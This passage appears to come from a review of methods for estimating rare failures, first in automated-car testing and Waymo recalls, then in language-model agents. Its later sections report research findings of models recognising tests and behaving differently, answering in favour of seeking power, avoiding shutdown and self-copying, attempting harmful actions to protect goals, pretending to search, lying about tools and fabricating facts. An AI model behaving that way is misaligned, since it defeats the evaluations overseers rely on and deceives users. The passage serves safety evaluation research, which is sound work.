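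Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach in 2006 on right-angle collisions at intersections with traffic lights. They based their estimates on post-encroachment time, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and found a promising relationship with crash records for the same intersections. They estimated that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts. The crash records were historical, so the comparison is an independent check but not a test of a forecast made in advance.

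The extrapolation works only if near-crashes and crashes have the same causes, so that a crash is a near-crash that went slightly further. In 2010, Guo, Klauer and colleagues examined this with the 100-Car data. They found a strong relationship between how often the two occur, and no evidence that their causes differ. But risk factors looked less dangerous when they counted near-crashes along with crashes than when they counted crashes alone. One possible reason is that a near-crash usually requires somebody to brake or swerve in time, which an inattentive driver is less likely to do.

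Automated cars can violate the assumption more severely. If a car's software brakes late for pedestrians, the car will have many close calls before it hits anyone, and the method will detect the problem. But if the software sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian, the car won't brake, and the pedestrian's position will determine whether the result is a near miss or a crash. If these failures are rare, late braking will account for almost all the near misses and determine the fitted curve. Other accidents, such as driving into deep water, may not be preceded by a low time to collision with anything.

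### Why simulated drivers crash too often

Drivers in learned traffic simulators often crash far too often, whereas safety engineers worry most about simulators that predict too few crashes. Real crashes are so rare that a very small flaw in a simulated driver can make its crash rate far too high. The human drivers in the insurers' comparison crashed 4.06 times per million miles, which at 30 miles an hour is one crash in about 30 million seconds. A simulated driver that copied people perfectly except for one crash-causing mistake every million seconds, or about twelve days of driving, would crash about 30 times too often.

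Drift makes such mistakes more likely. A developer usually trains a simulated driver to predict a person's next move from recordings, in which people mostly keep to the middle of their lane. In a rollout, the simulated driver continues from wherever its own last move took it. A small error may leave the car half a metre to one side. The recordings contain few examples of recovering from that position, so the simulated driver's next prediction is worse. Nearby simulated drivers then respond to a car in an odd position, and their predictions get worse as well.

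Ross and Bagnell analysed this for imitation learning in 2010. Suppose a driver makes an error with probability ε at each familiar step and, in the worst case, never recovers. An error at step t then spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps in a rollout of length T is about

ε(T − 1) + ε(T − 2) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2

With ε = 0.0001, a rollout of 100 steps has an average of 0.5 bad steps, and a rollout of 1,000 steps has about 50, so making the rollout ten times as long multiplies the bad steps by a hundred. A driver that can recover has far fewer bad steps, so some training methods include examples of recovery.

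The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark that began in 2023, measures this kind of realism. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark scores how probable the real continuation is given the simulated ones, using features such as speed, distance to other road users and whether anyone collides.

Since recorded vehicles almost never collide, an entry loses points on the collision feature when its simulated vehicles do. The benchmark can therefore detect a simulator with far too many crashes but not one with too few, because an entry with no crashes gets the best possible score on that feature. At one crash in 30 million seconds, a human driver would crash in about one of every 3.7 million eight-second clips, so 32 simulated versions of each clip can't show whether a simulator gets this rate right.

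Yan and colleagues tried to match the real crash rate in NeuralNDE, which they built from recordings of traffic at sites including a roundabout in Ann Arbor. A neural network proposes a move for each vehicle. If the moves would cause a crash, a second network changes them to safe ones. A third component, the conflict critic, lets a small share of these crashes happen. At the roundabout, the simulated vehicles crashed about 1.2 times per 10,000 km, close to the recorded rate.

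That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan and colleagues used crash records to set how many crashes the critic lets through. NeuralNDE also reproduced the distribution of near misses, which is better evidence because a correct crash total doesn't guarantee it. The settings may not suit another junction, since errors varied so much between junctions in the simulations by Liu, Prato and Markkula.

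A developer testing an automated car could also remove the excess crashes between simulated drivers by preventing those drivers from colliding. But if they also dodge every mistake the automated car makes, the simulation will produce too few crashes with that car and make it look safer than it is.

### Waymo's recalls for flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled its fleet several times in 2026 over situations its cars handled badly. Carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, and their reports describe what happened in some detail.

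The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove on instead of stopping. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, but it had no final remedy when it filed the report in May. Later that month, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

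A second recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event in Phoenix on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.

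The cars then entered closed lanes again. Waymo's next recall of this kind lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. Waymo says none of the incidents caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Federal investigators are examining a similar question about school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most incidents of Waymos passing stopped buses happened after the company had installed a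 fix.

These recalls show that failures remained after Waymo's testing before release, but not that a world model misjudged how likely those failures were. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads before the public freeway launch. But the two NHTSA reports don't mention a simulator or a predicted probability. The tests may have left out such closures, or engineers may have seen the failure and thought it acceptable.

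Testers can also miss a failure by chance. A car that mishandles one closure in 200 will probably get through 100 test closures without a mistake, but a fleet that runs the same software and meets 1,000 closures a month will mishandle about five of them. Recalls are also a selected sample, because they leave out the faults that engineers found and fixed before release.

The incidents were not independent either. The 13 in the construction-zone report happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. If all 13 were independent, a 95% interval for the expected number over the same period would run from about 7 to 22. If there were only three independent occasions, the interval for the expected number of occasions would run from 0.6 to 8.8, which is much wider relative to the count. Neither report gives the number of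 freeway miles or closures, so an outsider can't calculate a failure rate or compare one with a prediction.

### Comparing a predicted crash rate with later crashes

Developers rarely publish both the crash rate a learned simulator predicted before release and the rate they later observed. Waymo has published part of such a comparison. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues described 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly with a person at the wheel who could take over. Whenever that person took over, the company simulated what would have happened otherwise. The report lists 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones. Nobody can check the 29 individually, because the person's intervention changed the outcome. Records from a later driverless fleet could test the combined rate of 7.7 contacts per million miles, but only if the fleet ran similar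 software on similar roads and the records included equally minor contacts.

A better test would fix those details and publish the prediction in advance. It would need a manageable number of crashes. Suppose a simulator predicts 10 crashes over some distance, but the true expected number is 20. If the developer rejects the prediction whenever 16 or more crashes occur, they would reject a correct prediction of 10 less than 5% of the time and this incorrect one 84% of the time.

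How long it takes to record 20 crashes depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's reported figures imply roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, so recording 20 takes about 29 million miles of driving. Its fleet covered that distance in less than two months in the spring of 2026. At the rate of deaths per mile for human drivers, recording 20 deaths takes 1.8 billion miles, or about nine years at the same pace.

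## Testing language-model agents for rare failures

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a file system, a web browser or a company's database. Suppose an agent deletes important data in one run in a million. The chance that 10,000 test runs contain no such deletion is 0.999999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99%. But a popular program can run 100 million times within a few days of release, and that many runs would include about 100 deletions on average. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean tests only give an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which would still allow 30,000 deletions in 100 million runs.

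An agent's failure can be rare because it takes an unlucky series of random choices after an ordinary request, or because it happens reliably but only after an unusual request.

### Rare outputs from the same prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a safe answer most of the time and a harmful one occasionally.

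*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small chat models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always generated its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. If the automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, its errors alone would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But it is probably not wrong that often, because it flagged answers to only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

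Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed. A suitable proposal is an altered copy of the language model that produces the failure more often. Both versions can report the probability of every token in a given text, so the weight of a whole output y is easy to calculate:

w(y) = product over all steps t of p(y<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens) / q(y<sub>t</sub> | earlier tokens)

Here p is the original model and q is the copy. If p gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.2, and q gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the weight is 0.0001/0.04, or 0.0025. As in the driving tests, the estimate is the average weight over all outputs from the copy, where outputs without the failure count as zero.

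An agent's rollout also contains replies from its tools, whose probabilities may be unknown. If both versions use the same tools, those probabilities appear in both p and q and cancel in their ratio.

With this approach, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. They trained the copy to produce the event more often and penalised it for departing from the original. When the penalty was too weak, the copy produced the event in only a few ways and the estimates were far too low, as happens when a crosswind test misses a route to failure.

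Their 319 events were harmless or nearly so. Most required a particular word to appear within 10 to 50 tokens. Others required several words, or a text that a simple classifier rated as profane. The single-word events have the advantage that their true probabilities can be calculated without waiting for the word to appear:

P(word appears) = E[ Σ p(word at step t | earlier tokens) × 1{word has not appeared yet} ]

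Each term is the chance that the word appears for the first time at step t. Every ordinary output therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the word never occurs in it. For the rarest reported single-word events, this method gave the true value to within about 1%.

The table shows how many outputs of the small model GPT-2 were needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The first four events occur in 10-token outputs. The last row is an average over ten single-word events in 50-token outputs.

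| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", then "was", then "and" | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| "the", then "was", then "people" | 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| "the", then "was", then "village" | 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| "the", then "was", then "connect" | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
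| One rare word | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

Training a copy wastes time on common events, because plain sampling finds them sooner, but it saves a great deal of time on rare ones. The saving was smaller when three words could appear in any order, and accuracy was lower on Gemma-2, which is about 20 times the size of GPT-2.

These results are good evidence that the method works, but on a much easier problem than an agent's failures. The training needs a score that measures how close an output is to the event, and here Yang and colleagues could use the probability of the word itself. A real agent may also write thousands of tokens before it does any damage, so the weights may vary much more. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that stable weights don't prove the copy has covered every way of failing.

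### Rare inputs to a predictable model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a language model outputs a given token on random input. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose their most probable token, so all the randomness was in the input. The inputs were random text of eight kinds, such as English words or pieces of Python code. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

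Importance sampling looks for a rare output token by favouring inputs that raise that token's score. Another method needs no example of the rare output. It records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, so tens of thousands of runs yield billions of combinations in which to look for the token.

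Squared error would hardly register a mistake in such small probabilities, so Wu and Hilton used a score that depends only on the ratio between truth and estimate:

loss = (true / estimated) − ln(true / estimated) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. By this measure, importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

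Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't search for examples. Some programs scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input leading to a chosen output, but the output's probability can still be estimated by treating the outputs as random. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no example and returns zero. It also reports that recombining internal activity mostly gives estimates that are too high, because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent. The follow-up instead uses a form of multilevel splitting.

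All of this work concerns single tokens and artificial text. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could block a single dangerous token, and that the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs and actions in the world.

### Forecasting the worst request from a small sample

Another approach avoids provoking failures at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p that a given request leads to the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even if no test answer shows it. They convert it into a score:

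ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above ψ is close to a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n requests should be near the score that one request in n exceeds, so setting the left-hand side to ln(1/n) gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

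Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose p is 10<sup>−4</sup> at the level that one request in 100 exceeds, and 10<sup>−3</sup> at the level that one in 1,000 exceeds. The factor is then 3/4, so the forecast is 10<sup>−2.25</sup>, or about 1 in 180, at 10,000 requests and about 1 in 49 at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, so it overestimated the danger more often than it underestimated it. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

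They also tested the forecasting method on misaligned actions, using 100,000 generated sets of instructions for an AI assistant and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 on questions where no test instructions had made that answer the likelier one. They note that a model may not act the way it answers multiple-choice questions.

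In all these tests the small and large samples came from the same source, and the large one was at most 1,000 times the size of the small one. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) checked the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

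Schwarzer and Niekum traced the error to several causes. Chance variation among the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, and a curved tail can shift it either way. But if the small sample lacks a rare kind of request that the large one contains, the forecast shifts downwards. They demonstrated this with a simulated agent crossing a grid, where 0.15% of layouts are full of traps. A sample of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. If the agent's scores on ordinary layouts carry no information about how dangerous the traps are, no formula can estimate that danger from a sample without them.

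One proposed remedy is to train the agent itself so that forecasts from small samples are accurate. On the grid, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. On a language model told to keep a password secret, it cut the error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Without a safeguard, though, the training improved the forecast partly by making the model worse, and the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

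### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has published a comparison of predicted and later failures, a kind of evidence mostly missing for automated cars. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

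For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at what it had done in real use. These are some of the results:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies | Observed / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremist content | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
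| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |

The forecast was too low for 12 of the 20 kinds, too high for 7 and correct for 1, a split that chance could easily produce. The observed rates summed to about 1.2 times the forecast rates. This is respectable calibration, but assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

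To find the source of the largest errors, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the errors came mainly from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

None of these failures was extremely rare. The least common occurred about twice in 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of missing it would be 90%.

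### Language models that play the tools and the user

An unreleased agent can't safely practise on live systems, so developers often have a second language model simulate the tools' replies. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) calls this second model a language world model. It predicts the next observation from a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's latest action, so it is a learned dynamics model that produces text.

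An agent can do damage that doesn't show up in text. Deleting a file, for example, may print nothing on the screen. If the simulator fails to record the deletion, the agent may later "open" the missing file without trouble, and the mistake looks harmless. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports that language models are almost perfect at simulating actions that change nothing but do very badly when several parts of the state change at once. Destructive commands often change many things at once, so these simulators are likely to be least reliable when an agent does serious damage. Simulators that language models write as code also have gaps. In *TESS* (2026), one let a robot switch on an unplugged appliance.

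Such errors could make an action look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *GlobeBench* (2026) warns that an agent trained in a faulty simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If that happens, errors that make bad actions look successful would matter most. It also cautions that its test covers one step at a time, so a high score doesn't show that a simulator is reliable enough for training.

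Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tools more realistic for coding agents, using about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another language model a real and a simulated session and asked it which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, where 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell them apart. In the same setting, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions.

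That is encouraging for common behaviour but less so for rare harm, because a simulator that never produced a one-in-a-million disaster would fool the judge just as often.

Simulated users have a clearer bias. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information up front, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated user gave its phone number before the agent asked for it, which removed a step the task was designed to test. *OmniSimulator* (2026) describes a similar tendency to predict too many positive reactions, such as engaging with a video, and reports that further training reduced it.

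A cooperative simulated customer can hide failures that begin with a misunderstanding, but simulated users can also make an agent's score too low. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that they made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones.

These studies measure cooperation, task success and realism, but they do not compare how often serious harm occurs in simulated and real environments. The nearest direct example of a harmless-looking prediction is in *MiraBench* (2026), where a model was told that a robot fails to lift a milk carton but generated a video of the robot lifting it. Simulated tools plausibly understate harm too, but the evidence is indirect.

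### Where agents differ from cars

In a driving simulator, the engineer has to estimate how other road users behave. With a language-model agent, much of the randomness comes from the agent's own outputs, and the developer can get their exact probabilities from the model. But the developer doesn't know which tasks people will give the agent.

Suppose one task in 1,000 allows an agent to delete data, and the agent wrongly does so in one of every 1,000 such tasks. Across all tasks, this failure occurs once in a million. If a new product makes these tasks a tenth of all use, the rate rises to 100 in a million, although the agent hasn't changed. Wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Past conversations are the best guide to future ones, but people will give a more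 capable agent tasks that they never gave its predecessor.

Language-model agents' failures are also harder to define than crashes. In the simulated office in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model sometimes attempts a harmful action, then changes course and refuses the task. A grader who looks only at the ending would record a success, even though in a real office the damage might already be done.

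An agent may recognise a test from its wording and behave differently, which a car's software normally has no reason to do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 99–100% of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unprompted or behave differently. But in one set of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

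If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the test understates the danger. A test can also overstate the danger. In the household simulator of *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), agents often decided that a baby was a doll and carried on with a dangerous task, unless the instructions said that everything in the images was real. Some of them might have stopped for a real baby. More capable models are better at telling whether a scene is real, so both errors may grow as models improve.

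### Corrections tried on agents

Training on failures has had a modest effect on agents that use tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained an agent with randomly introduced faults, and its failures after temporary tool errors fell from 808 to 702. The agent gave up without calling the tool again about 240 times, down from 380, but made a wrong call about 460 times, up from 428. Such mistakes are common and mostly harmless, so the result provides little evidence about catastrophes.

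Adversarial search is routine for chat models, and forecasts can help direct it. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap language model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that would write fewer but better ones. They picked the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was usually more successful. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they picked correctly 79% of the time.

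Disagreement between simulators could serve as a warning, as it does in a model ensemble. Seshadri and colleagues found that using a different language model to play the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. But if all the simulated users are too cooperative, their results will agree even on tasks where real customers would cause trouble.

Importance sampling has worked on short texts and chat answers, but researchers have only proposed using it for an agent's rare, serious failures. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but have not done so. Yang and colleagues describe how their method might estimate the chance that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command. They would steer the copy towards the command alone, which is easier to score,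 and count only the runs in which the agent also had the permissions. Checking the estimate would require a test environment in which the true rate of such a failure is known, and Yang and colleagues name the lack of one as a main obstacle.
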